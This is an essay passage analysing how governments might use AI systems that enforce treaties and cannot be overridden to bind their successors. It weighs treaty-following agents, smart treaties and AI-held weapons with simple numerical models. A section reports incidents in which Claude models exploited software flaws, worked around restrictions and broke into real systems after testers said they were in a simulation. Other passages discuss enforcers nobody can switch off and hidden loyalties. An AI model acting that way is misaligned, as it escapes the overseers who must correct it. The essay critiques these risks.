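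The earlier model shows why such pacts attract dictatorships as well as democracies. Dictators stayed out of human rights courts because of C, what a government loses by being checked itself. A pact against coups checks only the people trying to remove the government, so C is close to zero for any incumbent. With C at zero and the earlier invented figures, the new democracy and the dictatorship both join if 30e > 5, meaning that e, the chance that enforcement works, is above about 0.17. Signing therefore doesn't show whether a government is democratic. Like the dictators who use the International Criminal Court against their rivals, an autocrat can accept outside force because he expects it to be used against somebody else.

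The rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia were open about this purpose. They founded the Holy Alliance in 1815, promising to help one another as Christian brothers. In a separate secret agreement that year, King Ferdinand of Naples promised Austria not to introduce changes incompatible with the old monarchical institutions. An army revolt forced him to accept a constitution in 1820. The three powers met at Troppau and declared that they could use arms to bring a state back into the alliance if a revolution there threatened others. Ferdinand had sworn to uphold the constitution, but once abroad he asked for help against it. Austrian troops entered Naples in March 1821 and restored him as absolute king. The arrangement had most of the elements of a precommitment contract.

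Sampford and Palmer, in *The Theory of Collective Response*, discuss this precedent and the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to keep communist states communist by force. They answer that a king's claim to speak for his people was a fiction, whereas an election gives a fair approximation of what people want, so nobody should reverse the people's choice without their consent. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar distinction by refusing contracts to autocrats and to governments facing a popular movement. These are good reasons for treating a freely elected president differently from Ferdinand, but they help much less with a president who won an election after excluding his strongest opponents. In ECOWAS, the other presidents have to decide which kind of president is asking for troops.

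In September 2023 the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger made their own pact, agreeing to treat an attack on one as an attack on all and to help one another against armed rebellion. If Nigeriens took up arms to restore an elected government, their rulers could call in the armies of Mali and Burkina Faso, as Ferdinand called in Austria's.

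## Proposals for AI systems that enforce agreements between states

West African governments threatened to intervene in Niger but never did, and the courts and fines in the earlier cases also depended on somebody being willing to act. An AI enforcer, a system that detects breaches of an agreement and itself applies the penalty or blocks the act, could in principle remove the need for someone to decide to act. Nobody has built one, but several proposals exist, differing mainly in how much control governments would keep.

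The proposals all address distrust between states. Two rivals might both gain from limiting their weapons, but neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. Lock-in starts from distrust within a state, between a government and its possible successors. The two problems overlap because a promise that foreigners can rely on for decades has to hold no matter who wins the next election or stages the next coup. The proposals therefore affect future governments even when they don't mention them.

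### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

The mildest proposal leaves each state in charge of its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) expect governments to hand much of their military, intelligence and economic work to such agents. In *Treaty-Following AI*, they propose that a state's agents obey its orders except where an order would breach a designated treaty.

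At present, a government that wants to break a treaty needs officials to carry out the order. Some would rather not, some might leak it, and some fear foreign sanctions or prosecution. They may also worry that their careers will suffer if a later government disapproves. An AI agent that was loyal to its government and indifferent to the law, which Maas and Olasunkanmi call a henchman, would have none of these inhibitions. It might even break a treaty without orders to help its government. Other states could not tell whether somebody had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would find it hard to prove its good faith.

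Before acting, a treaty-following agent would check whether its plan might breach any clause of the treaty, considering the plausible readings of that clause. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse to act if the risk was above a set level, which the treaty itself might specify. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would accept agents that ignored their own side's interests when a clause has several defensible readings. Each state's agents might therefore read the treaty in that state's favour, as its lawyers do now.

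A state is legally responsible for conduct that it effectively controls. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state controls its AI agents because it supplies their computing power and will, or should, be able to stop them at a moment's notice. A successor government could use the same control to switch the agents off.

A later government would be bound only while it stayed in the treaty and kept using the same kind of agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave the rules on exit open. They also ask how the constraint would survive when new models replace old ones. Today's agents could be given the job of making sure that later ones follow the treaty, but they would need so much access and authority that most states would refuse, and the arrangement would be dangerous if the agents had hidden aims. Another possibility is to make agents connect to an outside server that works only with certified, unaltered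 models. A determined successor could still run other agents in a secret data centre or through private companies, or divide a forbidden operation among several agents, each of which might judge its own part lawful.

As a lock-in device, this has the same weakness as the earlier model, since the agents would bind a law-abiding government more tightly than the successor it feared. They might still cause delay, which matters in a coup. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that a treaty could forbid helping a coup against a government, whether elected or "simply incumbent". They seem to have foreign interference in mind, but the same clause would also stop local plotters from using the army's agents, and it would protect dictators as well as elected leaders.

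### Money that moves automatically

Another approach takes a deposit from each state in advance, so that punishing a state does not require its cooperation. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, examines Reinsberg's suggestion that states write agreements as programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and payments that a network of computers maintains without a central bank. Lehmann compares such a program to a ticket machine, which can only give out what is already inside it. The program does not need AI, although an AI system could decide when a breach has occurred.

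In Lehmann's example, Nation A and Nation B have long been close to war, and each fears the other will strike first. They agree that an aggressor must compensate its victim. Since nobody could collect the money during a war, both pay into the program beforehand.

As an invented example, suppose each nation deposits $4 billion, a first strike is worth $3 billion to the attacker, and the program has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. The attacker's expected loss is 0.9 × $4 billion, or $3.6 billion, which is more than the strike is worth. But a blockchain can hold only cryptocurrency, whose price is volatile. If the price falls by a quarter, the expected loss drops to $2.7 billion and the attack becomes worthwhile. To deter an attack even if the price halved, each nation would have to deposit about $6.7 billion at the start. For comparison, Lehmann notes that Iran deposited the equivalent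 of $3.95 billion in 2024 money under a 1981 agreement, and Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003. Both used ordinary money and a third party they could trust.

The harder problem is how the program would learn of an attack. Nation B has a reason to report one that never happened, and Nation A has a reason to deny one that did. Somebody else must have the authority to signal a breach, so enforcement depends on that person's judgment. Reinsberg suggested using a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. But somebody still has to decide whether the event occurred, and a market that treated its own price as the truth would be easy to manipulate. Sensors could report an attack automatically, but they can fail, and whoever ran them would become the trusted third party. Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is little more than a deposit with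 a neutral party, with the added trouble of cryptocurrency. The smart treaty's main advantage is that the money lies outside any country's jurisdiction.

People can also override a program that runs on a blockchain. In June 2016 somebody exploited a programming error to take about $50 million from a program on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. The program had run exactly as written, but the people who ran the network agreed to rewrite the record and undo the theft.

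Lehmann does not discuss changes of government. A successor would inherit the deposit and could break the agreement whenever it thought the gain was worth the money it would lose. A government could use the same device for lock-in by depositing money that the country would lose if anyone cancelled elections. But a usurper might not mind the country losing money he never held. The accounts are also vulnerable because a single secret code, or private key, controls each one. An invader who captured the victim's key could collect the fine paid for his own invasion.

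### A promise of restraint from the strongest state

The amounts would have to be far larger if one country became much more powerful than all the others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a case in which the United States develops AI that can outperform people at nearly every mental task well before its rivals do. Those rivals might fear for their survival and attack first. Patell and Guest do not assume that AI would actually give the United States that much power, since the fear alone could cause a war. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to destroy or subjugate other states.

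Their formal model shows why this is difficult. Suppose an aggressive government would gain V from using its advantage and lose m by breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 100 and m is 30, it will make the same promise as a peaceful government, wait until it is strong enough, and then break the promise for a net gain of 70. Spending money at the outset does not help, because the money is gone whatever the government does later, and an aggressive government would gladly spend it to avoid an early war.

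Powerful AI could make V so large that any penalty other states could impose would be trivial by comparison. Intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and it is the closest any of these proposals comes to addressing domestic successors. But they are concerned with a foreign government that trusts this president and not the next one, rather than an American party that wants to bind the next president. One of their remedies, continuing diplomacy, would keep foreigners informed of a change without preventing it. Another, giving Congress more power over first strikes, would restrain a later president until a later Congress repealed the law.

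One measure they suggest, which needs no great technical breakthrough, is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI systems should behave. This resembles treaty-following AI and has the same weakness. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a successor who controlled the weights could keep using the model without the restraint.

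Their more speculative mechanisms would be harder to escape. In one, the United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A later president would inherit this arrangement and could not cancel it alone, but might build replacements at home first, or use new weapons to take the chips back.

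Another mechanism, the active shield, is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its software must detect whether an attack has taken place, but the owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A simpler version would disable a missile that entered a particular country's airspace, so its software would need only the missile's location. Active shields would bind a successor if they made up most of the arsenal and he could neither tamper with them nor secretly build ordinary weapons.

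A third mechanism would punish a first strike automatically, for example by cutting the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Once a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They are unsure whether an automatic punishment should have a similar override. A very powerful state might find a way to use the override, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

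Patell and Guest also discuss "succession", by which they mean a change of AI system rather than a change of government. A restrained system could refuse to help build its replacement unless the replacement had the same restraint. They warn that this would make mistakes in an AI system's aims harder to correct, and that somebody could use the same method to make malicious aims permanent. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept their speculative mechanisms today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

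### AI systems that hold the weapons

The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, goes furthest. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when one power is rising and another declining. The declining power may fight early because its rival cannot credibly promise to be gentle once it is stronger. The essay considers two ways AI could end such rivalry. One country might outgrow all the others, or, if nobody could be sure of winning, governments might all prefer to give up their hard power (their means of physical coercion) in return for a guaranteed share of the future.

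AI systems would negotiate the settlement and could then control the weapons. The systems would enforce a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee to do. No government would have the force to switch the enforcer off. The settlement would bind every later government on the matters it covered, though the parties could choose to leave some matters open, such as cultural change.

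The essay gives two main reasons for thinking this feasible. First, leaders will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, so the final step may look smaller to them than it does now. They would need only a deal better than war or being hopelessly outgunned within months, not complete trust. Second, advanced AI systems could check one another in ways that people cannot, by inspecting one another's weights, keeping a model in joint custody, or training a new one together. The essay concedes that inspecting weights does not by itself show how a model will behave, and that one side could sabotage the joint training, but argues that verification only has to be good enough for the parties to agree.

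That reply is convincing for a limited agreement that the parties can revise, but much less so for a permanent surrender of arms, because nobody could fix a flaw that the checks had missed. The essay predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive ones, perhaps very quickly. If so, governments might have little time to learn from the small ones. A reader commented beneath the essay that rivals who cannot bear the uncertainty might fight instead of negotiating. The essay acknowledges that rapid change makes promises harder to trust, but argues that it also increases the pressure to reach a deal. It does not show which effect would be stronger.

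The essay's historical precedents are weaker than they look. It mentions the American states, which gave their hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union. But EU members kept their armies and the right to leave. The American example is closer, because federal troops stopped eleven states from leaving in the 1860s, though Americans could still elect a different federal government and amend its constitution.

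The essay discusses domestic politics only near the end. The settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made, and if the AI systems were loyal to leaders instead of countries, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the result permanent. The essay presents this as a danger to the public and does not discuss leaders who fear being replaced, although a leader who achieved it would have no successor to worry about.

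### What "cannot be overridden" would require

A new government that wants to escape an agreement enforced by an AI system could order the system to stop if it holds a valid key, a secret code that authorises commands, payments or launches. The states could divide the key so that overriding the system requires several of them to act together.

A government without the key could disable the hardware instead. The chips that run AI systems need electricity and cooling, and a government can cut off both inside its own borders, so the enforcer would have to run abroad or in several countries at once. Anyone able to update the software could also disable the enforcer, less visibly, by installing a version that enforces nothing. Freezing the software would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from fixing errors.

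Interpretation is a less obvious way to escape enforcement than disabling the enforcer. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal gave officials a reason to disobey European courts without disabling any of them. A government could similarly claim that its conduct was not a breach, or deceive the enforcer about the facts. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that states could plant false evidence of how governments apply a treaty, and cite a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. A human tribunal could correct such mistakes, but governments could then put pressure on its members. Finally, a government with an army can storm the data centre or resist the penalty, unless the enforcer is stronger than the army.

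The table lists who would control each of these under the main proposals.

| Proposal | Keys | Hardware | Updates | Interpretation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following agents | The state | The state | The state, unless an outside server locks the model | The agent, perhaps guided by a tribunal | The state |
| Smart treaties | Each state for its own account; the arbitrator for signalling a breach | The blockchain's network | The network | The arbitrator | The states |
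| Chips held abroad | The United States for ordinary use | The host country | The United States | The host country | The United States, if it can overpower the host |
| Active shields | The United States | The United States | The United States, unless the weapon is tamper-proof | The weapon's software | The United States, through its other weapons |
| AI-held weapons | The AI systems | Left open | The AI systems | The AI systems | The AI systems |

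The last row partly follows from the essay's assumption that AI systems would hold all hard power and keep the rules indefinitely. The essay does not specify who would own the buildings and power stations, though an enforcer with every weapon could presumably defend them. The other proposals all leave a successor at least one way out. A smart treaty puts the deposit beyond a government's reach but does not stop the forbidden act, and chips held abroad are vulnerable to any government that can seize them.

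A government that wants lock-in may not need everything in the last row. It needs an enforcer that the successor it fears cannot override alone. Dividing the key among several states might provide that while still letting them correct mistakes together. But the enforcer would then depend again on what other governments wanted. Friendly governments could protect a successor by agreeing to switch the enforcer off, much as Poland and Hungary shielded each other in the EU. Preventing this would mean removing joint override, which is also the last means of correcting the system.

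### How far present systems can be trusted

AI systems in late 2026 still do things their developers have tried to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its model Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, though the company judged the harm minimal and regarded earlier incidents as more serious. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which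 Claude models broke into real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. The models in all these security tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so a released model would probably behave better than these results suggest. But the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong aims is low, but acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling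 out misalignment". They thought the low estimate was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of their training or safeguards. That reassurance would not extend to an enforcer that could defeat an army, because its abilities would not be limited in this way. After the incidents it reported in October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, but nobody could similarly restrict an enforcer that could not be overridden.

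## Which domestic groups would want an AI enforcer nobody can override

A government that feared its successors enough might accept an AI enforcer despite such faults. Suppose a country has just held its first free election in twenty years, and the new government has a small majority. The army has staged three coups since independence, and the largest opposition party promises to close hostile newspapers and take control of the courts. Several states invite the government to join a treaty that requires members to hold regular elections, keep soldiers out of politics and respect minority rights. An AI system enforces the treaty. It can lock the army's vehicles and weapons and freeze the state's foreign accounts. Once the system is running, no member can leave the treaty, amend it or switch the system off.

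No country has received such an offer, so the reactions below are inferences from the earlier cases, and the numbers are invented.

### How each group would see the offer

The government has the clearest reason to accept an AI enforcer. Its ministers could go to prison after a coup, and the treaty would protect them even if no foreign government was willing to send troops. But while they were in office, the same system would stop them from postponing an election or using the army against a rebellious province. Most of them would probably prefer an enforcer that only they could override, but it would not protect anyone else.

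The opposition might support the treaty, depending on how it expects the government to treat it. It has only a 30 per cent chance of governing next, so it is more likely to need protection than to face restraint. Suppose it would lose 100 from being restrained in office, an expected loss of 30. If it trusts the government to leave it alone, it might value protection at 10, an expected gain of 7, and it opposes the treaty. If it expects the government to ban it, it might value protection at 60, an expected gain of 42, and it supports the treaty. Maxwell Fyfe lost interest in a European court once his party was in office, but an opposition that had agreed to this treaty could not back out after winning an election.

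Senior officers would lose the political influence that comes from being able to remove a president. Younger officers might be glad of a system that spared them from choosing sides. But even officers with no political ambitions would object on professional grounds, because a system that can lock the army's weapons during a coup can also lock them by mistake during an invasion.

A minority region might be the strongest supporter. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster writes that constitution writers may guard against sudden passions but rarely against permanent ones. His example is Bulgaria, where hostility to the Turkish minority was strong. Its 1991 constitution gave minorities the weakest protection of any new constitution in Eastern Europe, and much of that protection was due to pressure from the Council of Europe. Elster also thinks minorities seem to deserve absolute protection that even a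 large majority cannot change. A region that will always be outvoted therefore has a better argument for an enforcer nobody can override than a party that expects to win elections does. But the region could never leave the country if the treaty fixed the country's borders as well as the region's rights.

Businesses would care about property and debt. Holmes's point that a government can gain by binding itself applies to borrowing, because lenders charge less when they expect repayment. Suppose lenders want to earn 3 per cent on average and see a 10 per cent chance each year that the government will repay nothing. They have to charge about 14.4 per cent. If the enforcer reduced that chance to 2 per cent, they could charge about 5.1 per cent, saving the government roughly $930 million a year on debts of $10 billion. Local firms would probably borrow more cheaply too. But exporters with foreign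 investors may already have access to international arbitration, so they would gain less, and firms that depend on government favours would lose.

The government, the region and part of business would therefore probably support the enforcer, while most senior officers would be against it and the opposition is undecided. That might be enough support to ratify a treaty, but the main opponents would be the officers, who control the weapons.

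### An insecure autocrat with the same army

Now suppose the president is an autocrat who faces the same army and opposition. He would refuse the treaty because it would force him to hold elections. He would want one that prohibited only coups, like the clause that *Treaty-Following AI* mentions.

Like the dictators Johns and Parente studied, he would want to control the evidence, so he would negotiate hard over whether the enforcer gathered its own or relied on reports from his security services.

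A dictator might also want to bind himself on economic policy. Elster describes Chinese farmers in the 1980s who doubted that the new freedom to farm privately would last, so they often spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them. China's leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but they held all the power and had no way to give it up. An AI enforcer would provide a way, so a dictator could attract investment by guaranteeing property without promising anything about elections. The resulting growth might help keep him in office.

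### How much error a government could tolerate

Extending the earlier model shows what the government gains from an enforcer that always works. In that model, the new democracy had a 30 per cent chance of a hostile successor who could do it 100 units of harm, and perfect enforcement was worth 30 − 14, or 16, before subtracting the fixed cost of 5.

An enforcer that works half the time is worth 0.5 × 16 − 5 = 3, and one that always works is worth 16 − 5 = 11. The stronger enforcer is therefore better only if the expected loss from errors that nobody can correct is below 8. A 4 per cent chance of losing 200 would cancel this advantage. That loss is twice the harm the government fears from its rival, which seems reasonable for a system that disarms the army during an invasion. The comparison assumes that the weaker enforcer's mistakes do no harm, because the government can ignore them or appeal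 against them.

The AI enforcer looks better if ordinary courts restrain a law-abiding government more reliably than its rival. Suppose a court would hold the government to its obligations 90 per cent of the time but the rival only half the time. The court would then be worth 15 − 12.6 − 5, or −2.6, to the government, which would not join. The alternative to the AI enforcer would now be no enforcer, so the government could tolerate an expected loss from the AI of up to 11, equivalent to a 5.5 per cent chance of losing 200.

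The length of the commitment matters more than either calculation suggests. A 0.4 per cent annual chance of a disastrous error becomes about 3.9 per cent over ten years and 18 per cent over fifty. If such an error causes a loss of 200, the expected loss rises from 7.9 to about 36. A permanent enforcer would also restrain hostile governments in later decades, which the model leaves out. But ministers worried about the next election or coup have little reason to give much weight to either the benefits or the errors of those decades.

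An established democracy would probably refuse at any level of reliability, since in the earlier model better enforcement only adds to its losses. With an expected loss of 8 from errors, joining would be worthwhile only if its chance of a hostile successor exceeded 27.5 per cent. A bitterly divided old democracy might reach that figure, but its government would then be weighing the offer as an insecure government does. Other established democracies might encourage their neighbours to join, as Moravcsik expects them to do with human rights courts. They might also accept an AI enforcer to secure an arms agreement with a rival state, which is a different motive from lock-in.

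The insecure autocrat would tolerate the most error, because a treaty that prohibits only coups would barely restrict him. If he has a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 in a coup, and would lose 5 from the treaty's restrictions, perfect enforcement is worth 55 to him. He would therefore accept up to a 27.5 per cent chance of an enforcement error that made him lose 200. The problem is worse than these figures suggest, because much of the damage from an error would fall on the population, and he could ignore that damage.

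### Whether one generation may bind the next

Lock-in always limits later voters, but so far they have had some way out. Sánchez-Cuenca observes that commitments made through institutions are never fully credible, because rules are not physical devices and people can always override them. Article 79 of the German constitution forbids certain amendments, but nothing forbids amending Article 79 itself. Elster similarly notes that people can hand their savings to a bank that will not return them for a year, whereas a society has nothing outside itself to hold it to its promises, apart from international bodies with enforcement powers. An AI enforcer that controlled weapons would be a physical device outside the society, so the familiar objections to constitutional precommitment would apply to it in full.

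Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be consistent with a constitution that pre-empts later consent. According to the summary in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009), Holmes answers that a group cannot decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding. If every dispute could reopen the procedure, later generations could not govern themselves, so founders help them by making it hard to change.

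The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replies that this justifies much less than it seems to. Choosing a procedure leaves every outcome open, whereas precommitment in the proper sense rules some outcomes out. Kis sets out Waldron's two main objections to comparing such restrictions with Ulysses:

- Ulysses knew that the Sirens would make him irrational. Later citizens who reject a constitutional right may be perfectly rational and simply disagree with the founders.
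- Ulysses gave his crew an exact order. Judges receive abstract principles and have to decide for themselves what these require.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron imagines a citizen who loses an argument about rights and asks of the people who decided it, "Why them? Why not me?" A legislature has a fairly good answer, because she had an equal vote in choosing its members and they decided the matter by majority vote. Waldron thinks judges have a much worse answer. For an AI enforcer, the answer would have to be that a government signed a treaty, perhaps before she was born, giving the decision to a system that nobody she voted for can instruct or dismiss.

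He makes this argument for working democracies in which most people respect rights, and he allows that countries with serious defects in their legislatures may need something else. A country with a coup-prone army and an opposition that wants to close newspapers might be one of them. But the country may recover, and after forty years of peaceful elections it would be a working democracy still subject to the enforcer.

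Elster's doubts about the comparison come partly from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is exaggerated but closer to the truth than the usual view. He does recognise some real self-binding, as when Hungary's constitution-makers created a powerful court in 1989–90 that could strike down parliament's laws. Fidesz later filled that court with its own choices, which shows why a government might look for something stronger. But the same court may now frustrate Orbán's elected successors, so one generation's self-binding can also become an obstacle for the next.

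Kis offers the best defence of outside enforcement. He drops the assumption that later citizens will be irrational and asks which procedure is more likely to reach the right answer. Elected politicians sometimes go along with views they know are mistaken to avoid losing votes. Judges do not face this pressure, and a person without political influence can bring a case to them. This gives a community a reason to let judges overrule its parliament on basic rights, and Kis thinks the argument can extend to international courts.

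However, Kis requires that the community be able to remove or overrule anyone it authorises to decide. Parliaments cannot dismiss judges for an unpopular ruling, but a broad and lasting coalition can amend the constitution. An ordinary majority can also rewrite the law to meet the judges' objections and see whether they accept the new version. Kis says that amendment should be difficult, but not impossible for such a coalition. An AI enforcer without an override does not meet his condition, so even an argument for foreign judges does not justify it.

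A supporter could reply that the treaty protects elections, and so protects later majorities instead of restricting them, which works well while everyone agrees on what counts as an election. But Britain's parties agreed to put off a general election until the war in Europe was over, so the country held none between 1935 and 1945. A system with a fixed rule would have treated this as a breach. Allowing the system to make exceptions would give it the independent judgment that Waldron objects to, with nobody able to correct it.

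Some defenders of democracy may be tempted to judge an AI enforcer that nobody can override by the policies it protects. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes accuses both sides in American politics of judging limits on majorities this way. He says liberals want firm limits on racist majorities but not on majorities that redistribute wealth, and he finds conservatives no more consistent.

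### Emergencies that the founders did not foresee

Constitution-makers have often refused to bind their successors tightly because future governments might need freedom to act in an emergency. George Mason, a delegate to the American convention of 1787, hated paper money but would not ban it, because he could not foresee every emergency and thought the Revolutionary War could not have been fought under such a ban. In 1946 Italian legislators decided against protecting a stable currency in the constitution. One objection was that a government needs freedom to act in wartime.

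Elster illustrates the difficulty using monetary policy. A simple rule, such as never increasing the money supply, leaves no room to respond to a crisis. A rule that set out the best response to every possible event would be impossibly complicated. Governments have therefore left the decision to central bankers. Because these bankers may turn out to be disastrously rigid, Elster suggests letting a large majority of the legislature dismiss them. An advanced AI system might handle far more complicated rules than a person could, so complexity is a weaker objection in its case. But the founders would still have to write down what the rules were for, and they could get that wrong.

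People can also react badly to restraint they cannot escape. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, preferred to make orderly change easy. He compared the French to lunatics whom one should not tie up, in case the restraint enraged them. If voters could not amend an unpopular treaty, they might try to destroy the data centres, and the enforcer would then have to use force against the people whose democracy it was protecting.

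### Opponents who act before the system starts

The treaty would be most dangerous to the government between the signing and the day the system started. A general who would otherwise have waited for a better moment to seize power would have reason to act during that period, because no better moment would come.

Suppose that power is worth 100 to the officers and that a failed coup would leave them 40 worse off. A coup today has a 30 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40, or 2. If they wait, there is a 50 per cent chance of a crisis, during which a coup would have a 50 per cent chance of success. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40), or 15, so they wait. Once the government announces the starting date, waiting is worth nothing, and their best choice is an immediate coup, which is still worth 2.

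The government could try to offer the officers something worth more than 2, such as secure pensions or an amnesty for past crimes. In most transitions officers doubt such promises, because a later government can break them. The AI enforcer could make these promises reliable too, which would help the government win over the army. But it might then be impossible ever to prosecute torturers.

A government could instead start the system without warning. This would leave the officers no time to act, but also leave voters no time to object. Foreign rivals might also attack if they expected the enforcer to leave them permanently weaker.

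In July 1789, early in the French Revolution, Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the new assembly was meeting, and in September he summoned a regiment from Flanders. Elster connects these moves with the uprisings of 14 July and early October, which defeated the king. After his defeat, the assembly wrote into the constitution of 1791 that the executive could not bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The king had no part in accepting this limit, which recorded the outcome of a fight that had already happened. A treaty with an AI enforcer might come about in the same way.

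### Founders who write the rules for themselves

Elster describes how a bare majority can use a constitution to keep its policy after it becomes a minority. Suppose 51 per cent of the delegates favour strong property rights but expect to lose public support. They can adopt a clause that only a two-thirds majority can remove. An AI enforcer would let the same 51 per cent adopt a clause that nobody could remove.

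Sánchez-Cuenca argues that the most credible commitments are usually the hardest to make, because the people who can block a later change can also block the commitment. The exceptions are rules that are much easier to adopt than to repeal, and agreements reached in unusual circumstances, such as after a dictatorship. The treaty in the example has both features. One ratification vote could make it permanent in the first months of a new democracy, when parties have had little time to organise and voters may not know what they want.

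The political scientist Adam Przeworski objects that governments are seldom in the position of Ulysses, who bound himself before he heard the Sirens. Interest groups have usually reached a government before it binds itself, and it may commit itself to serving them. Sánchez-Cuenca gives the example of a government that wins over a television company by promising to keep out competitors. Elster replies that precommitment is not always corrupt, because a politician who cares about the public may still need a way to resist later temptation. This is true, but a corrupt commitment to an ordinary treaty can be undone, so it does less harm than one enforced by an AI that nobody can override.

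The most dangerous version would be an enforcer that was secretly or openly loyal to the leader who installed it. Coups and dictatorships have always needed many people to obey. In The Gambia the head of the army said he would not fight for Jammeh, and Jammeh left. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people, perhaps only those who controlled the systems. A treaty that locked every weapon in the country except those the president had authorised would prevent the army from removing him while leaving him free to cancel the next election.

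The treaty would therefore have to restrain the president's orders as firmly as the army's. Its members would also have to check that no minister, company or foreign government had built a hidden loyalty into the enforcer. People can usually shut down a system with hidden flaws when it misbehaves, but nobody could shut down this one. Even a small risk of hidden loyalty might outweigh everything else, because if the enforcer did serve one party, the government would have created the dictatorship it joined the treaty to prevent.

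### Enforcement without allies at home

Lock-in has so far depended on people inside the country. Moravcsik expected the European court to work mainly through citizens' resistance, and voters removed the Polish and Hungarian governments that European courts had criticised. An AI enforcer that could lock weapons would not need citizens to resist a government or vote it out.

Speed is the main attraction of an AI enforcer for a government with few allies. Niger's president was protected by a regional treaty, but the army opposed him and he remained a prisoner. An enforcer that acted within minutes might have stopped the guards who detained him.

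But reliance on domestic allies was also a check on error. If the Strasbourg court raised a false alarm, citizens and officials could decide that nothing was wrong and carry on. An AI enforcer would act on its mistakes whether or not anyone agreed. It might also weaken the country's own defenders over time, because parties, judges and soldiers who never have to protect an election may not learn how.

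Force can stop tanks from leaving a barracks, but it cannot give a parliament the votes to appoint honest judges or persuade an opposition to accept defeat. An AI enforcer would therefore work differently from past lock-in, even though the motive was the same. It would hold a state to certain rules without strengthening the groups that want to keep them, and a government that expected to need those groups on other matters would have to strengthen them separately.

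### Designs that someone could stop

Governments could keep part of the benefit by giving the enforcer an expiry date, a shared override or a narrow scope. The American Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 had both an expiry date and a narrow scope. Sánchez-Cuenca describes how Democrats in Congress, over Republican opposition, let the president negotiate lower tariffs. He could cut them by up to half, and his authority lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. A Democratic congressman assured the House that "we always can take it away". Congress has since widened and narrowed this kind of authority several times.

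An expiry date lets a country learn whether its enforcer works before renewing it. A three-year term would be too short for lock-in, because a hostile successor could let the system lapse. With the earlier figures, a ten-year term keeps the expected loss from errors at 7.9, just below the limit of 8, and would probably outlast at least one change of government. The danger returns near the end of the term, because a patient general or party leader can wait for the system to expire.

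A shared override would let a group of outside guarantors stop the system. Suppose any three of five guarantors can stop it. If each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real error, at least three will do so about 99 per cent of the time. If each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly blocking justified enforcement, at least three will do so about 6 per cent of the time. The enforcer is then worth about 10 to the new democracy, compared with 3 for an enforcer with no override, whose errors carry an expected loss of 8.

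This result depends on the guarantors judging independently, but in practice allies vote together, as Poland and Hungary did in the EU. On these figures, the shared override is still the better choice unless the guarantors would wrongly block enforcement about half the time. Its slowness is a more serious weakness. If the system disarmed the army during an invasion, three foreign governments might not agree to override it until the capital had fallen.

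The country's own parliament could also take part in the override. Norway requires one parliament to propose a constitutional amendment and a later one to adopt it, and Sweden requires two successive parliaments to approve. According to Kis, Waldron suggests that such delays are enough to deal with short-lived panics while leaving the majority in charge. A rule that two successive parliaments and three guarantors must agree would probably satisfy Kis's condition. It would protect against a usurper who controlled the parliament, as long as the guarantors did not support him.

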